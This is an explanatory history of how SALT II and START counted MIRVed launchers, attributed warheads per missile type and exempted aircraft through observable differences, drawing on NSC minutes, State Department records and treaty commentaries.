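The 180 launchers used up more than a fifth of the Soviet allowance of 820, but at first this probably constrained Moscow little. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had almost 500 MIRVed ICBMs in 1978–79. Even if nearly all the silos at the two fields had held SS-11s, the treaty total would have been below 700. If deployments later approached 820, Soviet planners could replace the SS-11s with SS-19s without raising the count. They lost the option of keeping SS-11s in these silos while using the whole allowance elsewhere. In return, they kept the freedom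 to put MIRVs on all 308 heavy missiles. Gromyko also had a bargaining reason to stress the burden, since in the same conversation he was asking for a ceiling of 1,250 on all MIRVed missiles, where Carter wanted 1,200.

### Fifty missiles at Malmstrom

American officials had faced the same problem with their own silos in January 1975. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had 200 Minuteman silos, and the Air Force planned to replace the single-warhead Minuteman II with the MIRVed Minuteman III in 50 of them. The two kinds of silo looked identical from the outside. The numbers are censored in the released version of Kissinger's briefing paper but appear in the minutes of the 29 January National Security Council meeting (1975). The Air Force had 500 Minuteman IIIs at other fields, and the 50 at Malmstrom would complete the planned force of 550.

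One counting rule under discussion that day would have penalised this. Under counting by complex, every launcher in a missile field counts as MIRVed if any launcher there is. Kissinger's paper explains that the rule addressed the risk that the Soviet Union might secretly put MIRVed missiles into ordinary silos, which would be especially worrying in fields that already had both kinds of missile. Carl Duckett of the CIA added that analysts could often recognise a MIRV deployment from its support base. A support base shows that a field has MIRVed missiles but not which silos they are in, so counting the whole field matched what the analysts could see.

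At Malmstrom, however, 50 MIRVed missiles would have counted as 200, so 150 of the 1,320 places under the Vladivostok limit would have gone to MIRVed missiles the United States did not have. The table shows how much room this would have left for the new Trident submarines, each with 24 missile tubes, after counting the 496 tubes on the Poseidon submarines.

| Silos counted as MIRVed | Minuteman silos | Total with Poseidon | Trident submarines that still fit under 1,320 |
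|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with Minuteman III | 550 | 1,046 | 11 |
| All silos in a smaller field of 150, if the 50 missiles went there instead | 650 | 1,146 | 7 |
| All 200 silos at Malmstrom | 700 | 1,196 | 5 |
| All Minuteman silos | 1,000 | 1,496 | None |

These figures agree with what Kissinger told the meeting. He said that after the sixth Trident the United States would have to remove some Poseidon or Minuteman III missiles, which his paper expected to happen in 1981. He also said moving the 50 missiles to a smaller field would make room for two more Tridents.

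General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that such a move would cost half a billion dollars, because the Air Force had already spent heavily on guidance systems and silo preparations at Malmstrom. A cheaper idea was to treat the 50 silos as a separate field, since their squadron could be separated geographically. Brown suggested moving the MIRV support building to the squadron, so that the visible sign of MIRVs would be next to the silos that had them. Schlesinger did not think this would help, because the base would still have a support facility and a suspicious observer would still count 200.

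Kissinger had also considered a different rule for each country, counting the United States by complex and the Soviet Union by visible changes to its silos. His paper conceded that the Soviets could correctly say their satellites were inadequate for checking part of the American count.

Another possibility was to let Soviet inspectors look into the Minuteman II silos. Brown said the Air Force could arrange for them to tell whether a missile had MIRVs, but he worried about what else they might see, such as the electronics, and wanted to restrict their movements. Ford remarked that this was more freedom of movement than he had ever heard anyone propose. Kissinger and Alexis Johnson, the chief negotiator, were sure Moscow would refuse. For some of those present, the expected refusal was part of the attraction. Iklé thought an offer might make the Soviet side stop pressing the issue, and Schlesinger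 said it would put the burden on the Soviets.

### Why Kissinger wanted to wait

Kissinger advised delaying the deployment until the Soviet position was clearer. His main reason was that the United States could not undo it, because under the proposed rule a silo once counted as MIRVed would continue to be counted that way. Crews had already removed three Minuteman IIs, and two Minuteman IIIs were at the site, but neither was in a silo yet. Waiting would also cost little. Brown estimated about $150,000 for a one-month delay and roughly $6,000 for each further month up to three, while Kissinger's paper gave $3 million for a delay of four to five months.

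Schlesinger wanted to go ahead. He said the Soviet Union had never shown much interest in the matter and had other ways of finding out what the United States deployed, including testimony to Congress. He also thought a pause would take pressure off Moscow to reach an agreement. Kissinger thought the Soviet side, after starting from all 1,000 Minuteman silos, would probably accept 550, "but it will cost us somewhere else". On this view, the owner of ambiguous silos might have to make a concession on another subject to get the right count accepted.

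Ford sided with Kissinger. If the Air Force installed the missiles and then had to count the whole field, the United States would lose, but if it waited and no problem arose, it could still install them. He thought the odds favoured waiting at least six weeks.

By March, as Kissinger told the National Security Council (1975), the Soviet side seemed unlikely to take the opening because it had declared existing national technical means adequate. Soviet negotiators had argued that satellites could recognise a MIRVed silo, so it would have been hard for them to complain that their own satellites could not. They may also have had less need to complain because, if Schlesinger was right about congressional testimony, they could learn the number of Minuteman IIIs from public sources, whereas the United States had no comparable source on Soviet silos.

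At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Fourth Common Understanding counts every launcher in a named area, which is much the same as counting by complex, though the finished treaty did not adopt that method as a general rule. None of the understandings on MIRVed launchers names an American field, so the United States obtained this method for 180 Soviet silos without accepting it for its own.

### Making later silos look different

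In both countries, only the silo's owner knew what was inside and could change how the silo looked. This is the best argument for resolving ambiguous cases by overcounting the owner's weapons, because it gives the only government that can remove the ambiguity a reason to do so. By the time anyone noticed the problem at Malmstrom, however, fixing it would have meant moving missiles or admitting inspectors. A visible difference is much easier to include while engineers are still designing the launcher.

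The Fifth Common Understanding applied this idea to launchers that either side built, converted or significantly altered on the outside after the treaty entered into force. Launchers for MIRVed missiles had to be distinguishable from those for other missiles by design features that an outsider could observe, and the same requirement applied to submarines. Article IV prohibited starting construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers, so for silos the requirement mattered mainly when a state converted old ones. If the United States had wanted to put Minuteman IIIs into more Minuteman II silos, it would presumably have had to give those silos some visible mark.

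The understanding did not affect silos that already looked alike or programmes already under way. It also never took legal effect, because the United States did not ratify SALT II.

Even a well-marked silo would only have shown which missile it was built to hold. A state could still have put a MIRVed missile into a silo marked for single-warhead ones, if the missile fitted. The launcher half of the type rule was the deterrent, since one MIRVed missile in a group of 400 silos marked as single-warhead would have made all 400 count as MIRVed. But to apply the rule, the other side would have needed evidence of what was inside a closed silo, which satellites could not provide.

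## How many warheads each missile was agreed to carry

SALT II sorted launchers into those that counted as MIRVed and those that did not. A silo for the four-warhead SS-17 and a silo for the ten-warhead SS-18 each took one place under the ceiling of 820, so the treaty totals gave only a rough idea of how many warheads either side had. To get from launchers to warheads, the two governments had to agree on a number for each type of missile. START called this the number of warheads attributed to the type. Multiplying it by the number of missiles and adding up the results gives the treaty total, known as accountable warheads:

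Accountable warheads = the sum, over all missile types, of (deployed missiles of the type × attributed number for the type)

If a state has 100 missiles that count as three warheads each and 20 that count as ten, its total is 300 + 200 = 500 warheads. The other side can count the missiles by satellite, at least those in silos and on submarines. The number of warheads attributed to each missile is set by agreement and stays the same whatever any particular missile carries.

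The total is an upper bound on the warheads on deployed missiles if the state has no uncounted launchers and puts no more warheads on any missile than its attributed number. Missiles that carry fewer only make the total too high. If the state in the example secretly put seven warheads on each of its 100 three-warhead missiles, it would have 900 warheads but a treaty total of 500. The total excludes warheads in storage, and separate rules usually attributed fewer warheads to bombers than they could carry.

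### The most a missile had flown with

SALT II limited the number of warheads on each missile, but not the total, and used flight tests as the evidence. Under Article IV, neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles (RVs) than that type had carried in any test up to 1 May 1979. The table shows the maximums listed in the treaty text published by the National Academies, next to the numbers the two governments agreed in 1987 to use for counting.

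| Missile | Most RVs in a flight test by May 1979 | Number agreed in December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
| Trident C-4 (Trident I) | 7 | 8 |
| SS-17 (RS-16) | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 (RS-18) | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 (RS-20) | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (RSM-50) | 7 | 7 |

A tested maximum can be a poor estimate of what a state has deployed. The United States had flown the Minuteman III with seven RVs but put only three on the missiles in its silos. The planned force of 550 missiles would therefore carry 1,650 warheads, while counting seven per missile would have given 3,850. The negotiators handled this in a separate understanding, where the United States stated that it had never deployed the missile with more than three RVs and would not test or deploy it with more while the treaty lasted.

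The limit on submarine missiles was looser. They could carry up to fourteen RVs, the Poseidon's maximum, even if their own type had flown with fewer. The Trident C-4 could therefore go from seven RVs to eight. Each side could also build one new type of light ICBM with up to ten RVs. The new ICBM's maximum became fixed after 25 launches, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

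Together with the ceiling of 820 launchers, these limits capped the total number of warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. With 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s carrying six, the Soviet Union could have had 6,152. If it had replaced the SS-19s with a new ten-warhead missile, it could have had 8,200. By Podvig's figures it had a little over 3,000 in 1978–79, so the freeze on warheads per missile still left room for that number to double.

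Engineers could have practised for a larger load of RVs without releasing them all. A bus might manoeuvre towards ten aim points and go through the motions of releasing an RV at each, but release only six. An agreed statement closed this loophole by counting towards the limit each manoeuvre for targeting and releasing an RV, whether or not an RV left the bus. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys and other devices for penetrating defences did not count, provided they looked different from those for releasing RVs.

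The negotiators also set minimum weights for RVs, since a missile can carry more of them if each is lighter. An existing type of MIRVed ICBM was not allowed to carry an RV lighter than the lightest it had already flown with. A single-warhead ICBM with no bus or similar targeting device was not allowed to carry an RV lighter than the lightest on any of the same country's MIRVed ICBMs.

The strictest minimum applied to a single-warhead ICBM with a targeting device, because such a missile already had much of what it needed to deliver several warheads. Its one RV had to weigh at least 50 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, which includes the targeting device. If the throw-weight was 1,000 kg, the RV had to weigh at least 500 kg, so a second RV of the same weight would leave nothing for the targeting device. Without this rule, a state could have flown the same missile with a single 150 kg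 RV and added two or three more later.

### The argument over tested and declared numbers

When President Reagan and General Secretary Gorbachev met in Washington in December 1987, their governments were negotiating a limit of 6,000 warheads for each country. Under that limit, the number of warheads attributed to each missile would affect how many missiles a country could keep. On 9 December a working group led by Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, discussed how to set those numbers.

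According to the State Department's record, the Soviet draft would have used flight tests to determine how many warheads to attribute to each type of missile. The American side wanted each country to declare a number for each existing type and let inspectors check it. Akhromeyev agreed that this would work well in peacetime, but he worried about a crisis. If the United States had tested its new MX missile with 12 or 14 warheads but declared 10, it could quickly add the rest, and he spoke of a rise from 10 to 16. He saw no reason to test a missile with more warheads than a state meant to deploy.

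Admiral Howe replied for the United States that it wanted to be free to modernise its missiles and test them with more warheads. If it deployed missiles with more warheads, it would declare the new number. He added that missiles could in any case carry more warheads than they had been tested with, and that adding warheads had drawbacks and would not necessarily be a good way to exceed the limit.

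Akhromeyev had the better argument about reloading, because a state is more likely to rely on a configuration it has already flown. The SALT II type rule had the same premise. But counting missiles at their tested maximum would have been much less accurate for American missiles than for Soviet ones. For the four Soviet types in the table, the 1979 maximum and the 1987 number are the same. If the tested maxima had applied to the American force of 1990, its 500 Minuteman IIIs would have counted as 3,500 warheads instead of 1,500, and its 192 Poseidons as 2,688 instead of 1,920. These two types alone would have raised the American missile total by about a third.

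The American side got the declared numbers it wanted. That evening's draft, also in the State Department's records, had figures for every American missile but blanks for seven Soviet types, including most of the submarine missiles, and left out the SS-N-23. Nitze asked for the missing numbers by morning. The joint statement of 10 December, published by the Reagan Library (1987), included them all and described the list as an assumption about how many warheads existing missiles carried. Either side would have to notify the other before changing a number, as Akhromeyev had suggested.

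The final treaty, signed in July 1991, went further towards meeting his concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which reproduces a US government commentary, explains that neither side could produce, test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its attributed number. The United States could therefore still count the Minuteman III as carrying three warheads, and its engineers kept whatever they had learned from flying it with seven, but they could not repeat those tests.

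British missiles were an exception to the testing rule. The United States was selling the Trident II to the United Kingdom, and it told the Soviets that Britain could test the missile with any number of warheads without affecting the American count. The United States promised to treat every missile launched from American soil as its own, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*.

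### From 500 missiles to 1,500 warheads

START limited warheads directly, which SALT II had not done. Its limits took effect in three stages after the treaty entered into force (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*).

| Years after entry into force | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Accountable warheads | Accountable warheads on ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
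| 5 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

The final limits also capped warheads at 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, or ten on each of 154 missiles, and at 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. A separate limit of 3,600 tonnes on total throw-weight restricted how many warheads a country could add later. Only the Soviet Union had to make cuts to meet this limit, because in 1990 it had 6,626 tonnes and the United States had 2,361.

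Under these limits, a ten-warhead missile counted ten times as much as a single-warhead one. A country with only ten-warhead missiles would reach the 4,900-warhead limit with 490 of them, far short of the 1,600 missiles and bombers otherwise allowed. START therefore gave each side a reason to choose missiles with fewer warheads, whereas SALT II had given each side some reason to put MIRVs on every missile that already counted as MIRVed.

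Both governments listed their forces as of 1 September 1990 in a memorandum attached to the treaty. The missile numbers below come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Dividing the warhead totals from the same source by these missile numbers gives the number of warheads attributed to each missile.

| Missile type | Deployed missiles | Attributed number | Accountable warheads |
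|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| MX (Peacekeeper) | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Minuteman III | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Poseidon | 192 | 10 | 1,920 |
| Trident I | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Trident II | 96 | 8 | 768 |
| *Total* | *1,672* | | *8,210* |
| **Soviet Union** | | | |
| SS-18 | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| SS-24 | 89 | 10 | 890 |
| SS-17 | 47 | 4 | 188 |
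| SS-N-20 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| SS-N-18 | 224 | 3 | 672 |
| SS-N-23 | 112 | 4 | 448 |
| Six single-warhead types | 1,138 | 1 | 1,138 |
| *Total* | *2,338* | | *9,416* |

The totals match those in the US commentary. To reach 4,900, the United States had to cut its accountable missile warheads by 40 per cent and the Soviet Union by 48 per cent. The table also shows that Soviet forces had grown without exceeding SALT II's ceiling of 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 744 of these missiles, which counted as 5,958 warheads.

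By signing the memorandum, the two sides agreed on the number of warheads attributed to existing missiles. They treated its other data as agreed only where the memorandum specified this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that either government could therefore later question how many missiles the other had without being told that it had already accepted the figure.

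### Empty silos and clustered warheads

Several rules made the total too high. Every deployed launcher counted as containing a missile, even if it was empty. A Trident submarine in overhaul with 24 empty tubes still counted as 192 warheads. A new silo counted once builders had dug it and poured the concrete, or a year after digging began, whichever came first. Without these rules, a state could have claimed that any silo was empty, and the other side could not have disproved this by satellite.

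The largest overcount came after the Soviet Union broke up and Ukraine sent the nuclear weapons on its territory to Russia. In July 1998 Ukraine's missiles still counted as 514 warheads, although no warheads remained there. According to a note in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the warheads stayed in the count until Ukraine destroyed the missiles' launch systems. Although inaccurate, the count kept up the pressure to remove equipment that could have delivered new warheads.

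START's warhead total could be too low because of one missile type, the Soviet SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three RVs that fell together on one target, and START counted each of these missiles as one warhead because the RVs could not attack separate targets. If all 326 SS-11s in the 1990 data had carried three RVs, they would have had 978, or 652 more than START counted. Only some did, so the actual shortfall was smaller. The exception applied only to the SS-11. On any new missile, each RV would count as one warhead even if all of them fell on the same target.

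### Missiles that did not exist yet

The memorandum could not give numbers for missiles that neither side had built. START therefore had a formula for new types:

Attributed number for a new type = the larger of (a) the most RVs the type has flown with, and (b) 40 per cent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest RV it has flown with, rounded down

For the first part, the negotiators again counted simulated releases. If a missile releases two RVs in a test and performs three more release manoeuvres without releasing anything, it counts as having flown with five.

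The second part is known as the 40 per cent rule. In the US commentary's example, a new ICBM has a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and its lightest RV weighs 100 kg. Forty per cent of 1,100 is 440, and 440 divided by 100 is 4.4, so the missile is counted as carrying at least four warheads, even if every test flight has carried a single RV. If one flight has carried six, the missile is counted as carrying six.

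American officials had worried in 1975 that a bus could be flown many times but release only one warhead each time. The two parts together dealt with this. Any extra release manoeuvres the bus made counted toward the missile's warhead number, and if it made only one manoeuvre with a light reentry vehicle, the missile's unused capacity counted instead.

The 40 per cent figure was a compromise. Modern missiles devote roughly half their throw-weight to RVs and the rest to fuel, guidance, the dispensing mechanism and other equipment. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, and the Soviet side insisted on 40 per cent so that the rule would never attribute more warheads to a missile than it could carry. As a result, the rule could undercount warheads on efficient missiles. For example, an efficient missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg could carry five 100 kg RVs but might be counted as carrying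 only four.

The rule was also less strict on single-warhead missiles than SALT II. To count as single-warhead, a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg needed an RV slightly heavier than 220 kg, a fifth of its throw-weight. SALT II's 50 per cent rule would have required 550 kg if the missile had a targeting device.

Much depended on whether a missile was a new type at all, since existing types kept their agreed numbers. The U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions* lists six differences, any one of which was enough to make a missile new:

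- a different number of stages
- a different kind of propellant in any stage
- a change of at least 10 per cent in launch weight
- a change of at least 10 per cent in the length of the first stage or of the missile without its front section
- a change of at least 5 per cent in the diameter of the first stage
- an increase of at least 21 per cent in throw-weight, together with a change of at least 5 per cent in the length of the first stage

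Throw-weight was the most contentious of these. Edward Rowny, who took part in the 1987 talks, considered it the best measure of a weapon's potential. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he said that the Soviet side refused to take it into account. The final definition included it, but only together with a change in length.

The 40 per cent rule did not automatically apply to a multiple-warhead missile with a fundamentally new design of front section, the part that holds the RVs. The joint compliance commission would have to decide whether the rule applied, and until then the missile would count according to its tests alone. Each side could have at most two such types. A silo might also enter the count before its intended missile had flown, leaving no test on which to base a number. Its owner would then have to declare that the silo held an existing type of missile and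 convert it later, unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

### Taking warheads off a missile

Downloading means reducing both the number of warheads on an existing missile and the number attributed to it. It is cheaper than destroying missiles, but a state can reverse it by putting the warheads back. Edward Rowny listed it among four major obstacles to the treaty. He recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the Soviets offered to carry fewer warheads per missile to seem less threatening. He objected that when they proposed cutting the SS-24 from ten warheads to five, they meant to keep the warheads they removed.

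American officials now feared that the Soviet Union would deploy a missile with fewer warheads than it could carry and add the rest later, as Akhromeyev had feared in 1987 that the United States would. The negotiators allowed this downloading, but they limited how much either side could gain from reloading by letting each country reduce its count by at most 1,250 warheads at any one time. A country at the limit of 4,900 missile warheads that put all 1,250 back would have 6,150, about a quarter more than permitted.

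Each country had one missile with its own rules. The American one was the Minuteman III, and cutting all 500 from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of the 1,250-warhead allowance. The Soviet one was the SS-N-18, which was listed with seven warheads in the 1987 statement but only three in the 1990 data. Soviet officials said in late 1990 that they had already reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the parts designed for seven. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter and added that the remaining front sections could not carry more than three. The United States accepted the lower number, but the reduction of four warheads on each of the 224 missiles counted against the Soviet allowance, using 896 and leaving 354 for other missiles.

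Beyond these two, each country could download at most two other existing types, by no more than four warheads per missile and 500 in total. The limit of four ruled out the cut from ten to five that Rowny had objected to. The SS-24 still counted as ten warheads when the treaty was signed.

Missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share an ICBM base. Without this rule, a single base might have held identical missiles, some counted as three warheads and others as one, much like the mixed fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The same restriction applied to missiles on submarines based next to the same ocean. The Soviet Union based all its SS-N-23s next to one ocean, so it would have had to download all 112 or none.

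If a state took more than two warheads off a missile, or any at all off a Minuteman III, it also had to destroy the platform that held the RVs and install a new one. Adding warheads would then presumably take new hardware as well as spare warheads. The safeguard was weaker than it looked, because the treaty did not define a platform, so each government decided for itself what to destroy, and neither side could verify the destruction. Inspectors could count the RVs on a selected missile, but the count would not show how quickly its owner could add more.

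Downloading could also restrict future missiles. If a country reduced an existing ICBM to six warheads, it could not deploy a new ICBM that counted as carrying more than six. The same rule applied to submarine missiles. Downloading the Minuteman III or the SS-N-18 did not trigger this restriction.

Judging by Arms Control Association figures, neither side had used these rules by July 2001, except for the SS-N-18. Each missile type was still counted as carrying the same number of warheads as in 1990, and the reductions had come from removing missiles. The United States had 5,695 accountable missile warheads, 795 more than it could keep after December. Taking two warheads off each of 398 Minuteman IIIs would have closed the gap.

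START II, signed in 1993 but never in force, would have relaxed the rules by letting each side download two existing types of missile by up to four warheads per missile, with no limit on the total, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. An analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists describes this as a cost-effective way for the United States to make the required reductions with its Trident and Minuteman III missiles. New START, signed in 2010, no longer attributed a set number of warheads to each missile. Its limit of 1,550 counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2010) explains, so removing a warhead lowered the count without any special rule.

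## Visible differences that exempted a bomber from the count

A ballistic missile has only one use in war, so counting a whole missile type under SALT II could be wrong only about what each missile carried. Large aircraft are harder to classify because the same airframe can do several jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 of its Myasishchev jet bombers, which the United States called Bisons, as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. The Soviet Tu-142, which hunted submarines, was closely related to the Tu-95 bomber. The U.S. Air Force planned to fit long-range cruise missiles to some of its B-52s and keep the rest as ordinary bombers.

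The treaty's negotiators started from a rule that counted every aircraft with a bomber's airframe, then made exceptions for aircraft that looked different. Without those exceptions, the totals would have included tankers and patrol aircraft. Counting only the aircraft that their owner described as bombers would have let either side keep extra bombers under another name.

The problem also extended to airliners. After President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, the Air Force studied whether wide-bodied transports could launch cruise missiles, according to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, a history from the Air Force's Air University Press. A Boeing 747 could have carried between 48 and 90 missiles. Congress criticised the idea, and it was abandoned in August 1979. Article VIII of SALT II would in any case have prohibited converting existing airliners to carry cruise missiles with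 a range over 600 km, except for a few test aircraft. But a 747 built from the start to launch such missiles would have counted as a bomber, and other 747s would then apparently have needed a visible difference to stay out of the count.

### Two standards of difference

Article II, in the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, listed the heavy bombers of 1979 as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tu-95 and Myasishchev. It also included future types that could do the same job as well or better, and any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles or ballistic missiles with a range over 600 km. Every aircraft of these types counted by default.

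A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a visible feature that shows whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. An aircraft that would by default count as a heavy bomber could be exempted only if it had a FROD indicating that it "cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber". The other side had to be able to verify the feature by national technical means, though the owner could help with cooperative measures, presumably such as parking the aircraft in the open.

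An externally observable difference was a weaker requirement, because it only had to tell two versions of an aircraft apart. If engineers permanently filled a bomb bay with fuel tanks and satellites could see the change, that would support a claim that the aircraft could not drop bombs. A stripe on the tail would show only which group the owner had put the aircraft in.

| Aircraft | What its owner wants to show | Difference required |
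|---|---|---|
| Any aircraft of a heavy bomber type, such as a tanker | That it is not a heavy bomber | FROD |
| A heavy bomber of a type named in 1979 | That it does not carry long-range cruise missiles | Externally observable difference |
| A bomber of any other type that includes cruise missile carriers | That it does not carry long-range cruise missiles | FROD |

The treaty does not explain why the weaker standard was enough for existing heavy bombers, but a mistake about them would have mattered less. A tanker that was not counted as a heavy bomber was exempt from every ceiling in the treaty. A B-52 without cruise missiles still counted toward the overall ceiling of 2,400 and was exempt only from the ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and cruise missile carriers.

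The stronger standard would also have been very hard for these aircraft to meet. Any B-52 had the range and lifting power to carry cruise missiles once mechanics had fitted the wiring and pylons, so an unconverted one had few features its owner could cite as proof that it couldn't carry them. Engineers could design such a feature into a new bomber from the start, which may be why future types did not get the same concession.

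A strict rule would have hurt the United States most. In June 1979 it declared 573 heavy bombers, nearly all of them B-52s, and 1,046 launchers of MIRVed missiles. If cruise missiles on a few B-52s had made the whole bomber fleet count, the American total would have been about 1,620, roughly 300 over the ceiling.

### Tankers and submarine hunters

SALT II applied the stronger standard to the 31 Soviet tankers. They mattered because they equaled a fifth of the 156 heavy bombers the Soviet Union declared. The Soviet Union would have had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give the tankers FRODs showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's job, but the treaty never entered into force. It also did not specify what engineers had to change.

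The two governments agreed to consider the Tu-142 a different type from the listed heavy bombers, so the default did not apply and the aircraft needed no FROD. The exemption covered Tu-142s "in their current configuration" for anti-submarine warfare. Soviet engineers could improve the aircraft for that work, but the text did not define how much change would end the exemption.

Exempting an aircraft by agreement was simple, but it gave neither side a test for classifying the next one. Any government could call a long-range bomber a patrol aircraft. The negotiators seem to have seen this danger, because they added that the Tu-142 set no precedent for other aircraft.

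### Strakelets on the B-52

The Air Force marked its first cruise missile carriers with strakelets, rounded fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. Air University confirms that Boeing added them to satisfy SALT II. Estimates from 1980 put the strakelets at $0.5 million of the $11.5 million cost of converting each bomber. The history calls the strakelet a functionally related observable difference (FROD), although the treaty required only an externally observable difference for a B-52. The first converted B-52G arrived at its base in New York in August 1981. The Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments were acting as if it were in force.

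The twelve missiles under each converted bomber's wings were easier to see than a fairing. But the strakelets stayed on the aircraft, while crews stored the missiles and their pylons as ready-made units that they could load quickly, so a B-52 with bare wings might still have been a carrier.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, examined the strakelets because of their price. According to its report *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), they also housed enlarged air inlets that supplied more cooling air to the B-52G's systems, including those supporting the cruise missiles. A B-52G secretly converted without strakelets would therefore have lacked some of the cooling that the standard conversion provided.

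In October 1981 the Air Force decided to convert all 96 of its B-52Hs, a later model, and 105 B-52Gs to carry cruise missiles, leaving 67 B-52Gs without them. It planned to put strakelets on the B-52Hs too, for $35 million, or about $365,000 each. But its engineers told GAO that the B-52H did not need the extra cooling that strakelets provided. Officials also said that its larger turbofan engines already set it apart from other B-52s, as the Soviet side had recognised in the discussions leading to SALT II. GAO questioned whether the strakelets were necessary and suggested that a special marking might be enough, if the aircraft needed a mark at all.

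The engines showed whether a bomber was a B-52G or a B-52H, but not whether a B-52H had been converted. If they had been the only visible difference, all 96 B-52Hs would presumably have counted as soon as the Air Force converted the first, even though the programme was due to run until 1990. This may explain why, according to the aviation history website AirVectors, the B-52Hs received no strakelets but each converted one got a pair of "elephant ear" antennas on its rear fuselage, which had no purpose except recognition.

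### When a difference could be trusted

A difference linked to function is hard to fake because the owner has to give up a capability. If the Soviet Union had removed the bombing equipment from its tankers and filled the space with fuel, it could not also have used them as bombers. But a B-52H could launch cruise missiles just as well without the elephant ear antennas, so the Soviet Union had to rely on the Air Force's word that a B-52H without them was an ordinary bomber.

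Which aircraft had to be marked also mattered. A Soviet tanker was exempt from the count only if it had a visible distinguishing feature, so an unaltered tanker would have counted as a bomber. On the B-52, the mark identified aircraft that counted towards an additional ceiling, so a cheat could have evaded that ceiling by leaving the mark off, although leaving off strakelets would at least have caused a cooling problem.

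The special marking GAO suggested would have proved no more than Kissinger's green cross on a warhead. But accepting it would have been less risky for the Soviet Union, because every B-52 still counted toward the overall total and Soviet analysts could look for missiles and pylons at the bases.

Even a functional difference gives reassurance only for as long as it takes to undo. If mechanics can turn a tanker back into a bomber in an afternoon, a photograph from that morning is of little use. But if the work takes a month per aircraft and only one workshop can do it, refitting 31 tankers takes more than two and a half years, which gives satellites many chances to detect it.

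SALT II set no minimum time or cost for reversing a change. It left the Standing Consultative Commission to agree on procedures for removing converted bombers from the count, and required those procedures to be based on functionally related observable differences (FRODs). Conversions in the other direction took effect sooner, because an ordinary bomber converted to carry cruise missiles counted as a cruise missile carrier when it left the workshop.

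The differences had to be visible, which limited what engineers could use. The most convincing evidence that an aircraft cannot drop bombs is usually inside or underneath it, in the bomb bay, wiring and release equipment, but satellites photograph aircraft mostly from above. A feature on top of the wing is easier to see but may have little to do with the aircraft's weapons. Without inspectors, the two sides sometimes had to choose between a difference that satellites could see and one that showed whether the aircraft could drop bombs.

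### The Backfire

The two sides did not agree on any visible difference for one Soviet bomber, the Tu-22M, known in the West as the Backfire. An American satellite photographed the new swing-wing aircraft at Kazan in August 1969. The Space Review describes its intended missions as medium-range bombing and attacks on American aircraft carriers, but American officials feared that it could also reach the United States.

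Analysts could see the Backfire but could not tell its range by looking at it, because a bomber's range depends on its load, speed and altitude, and on whether it refuels on the way. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) called the dispute over the aircraft one of the most vexing in the talks and traced it to uncertainty about the bomber's capabilities, production rate and deployment.

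The United States first tried to bargain over numbers. According to Air University, it offered in September 1975 to leave 200 to 400 Backfires out of the count if an equal number of American cruise missile carriers were left out. The Soviet Union refused. In January 1976 the United States proposed allowing 275 Backfires outside the ceiling of 2,400 until 1982, and unlimited numbers from then until the treaty expired. In return, the Soviet Union would not base them where they could reach the United States without refuelling, practise attacks on it or deploy tankers for them.

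Limits on bases and exercises could have partly replaced a visible difference, since satellites can see where aircraft are parked. But a bomber can fly to another base in hours, so the limits would have been easy to reverse. The Soviets were willing to discuss basing but insisted that the Backfire was a tactical aircraft and should not count. In March 1977 Carter proposed leaving it out in exchange for assurances.

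SALT II relied on a written Soviet assurance about the Backfire bomber. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the aircraft intercontinental capability. The Soviet Union would not increase the Backfire's radius of action enough to reach the United States, give it that reach by refuelling it in flight, or raise its production rate. In an earlier version recorded by the State Department, the Soviet side had put the radius of action at 2,200 km.

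The statement promised to keep production at "the present rate" but gave no number. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* shows that Washington had told Moscow in advance that it would announce a limit of 30 aircraft a year, because the issue mattered for Senate ratification. Brezhnev confirmed the figure. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential.

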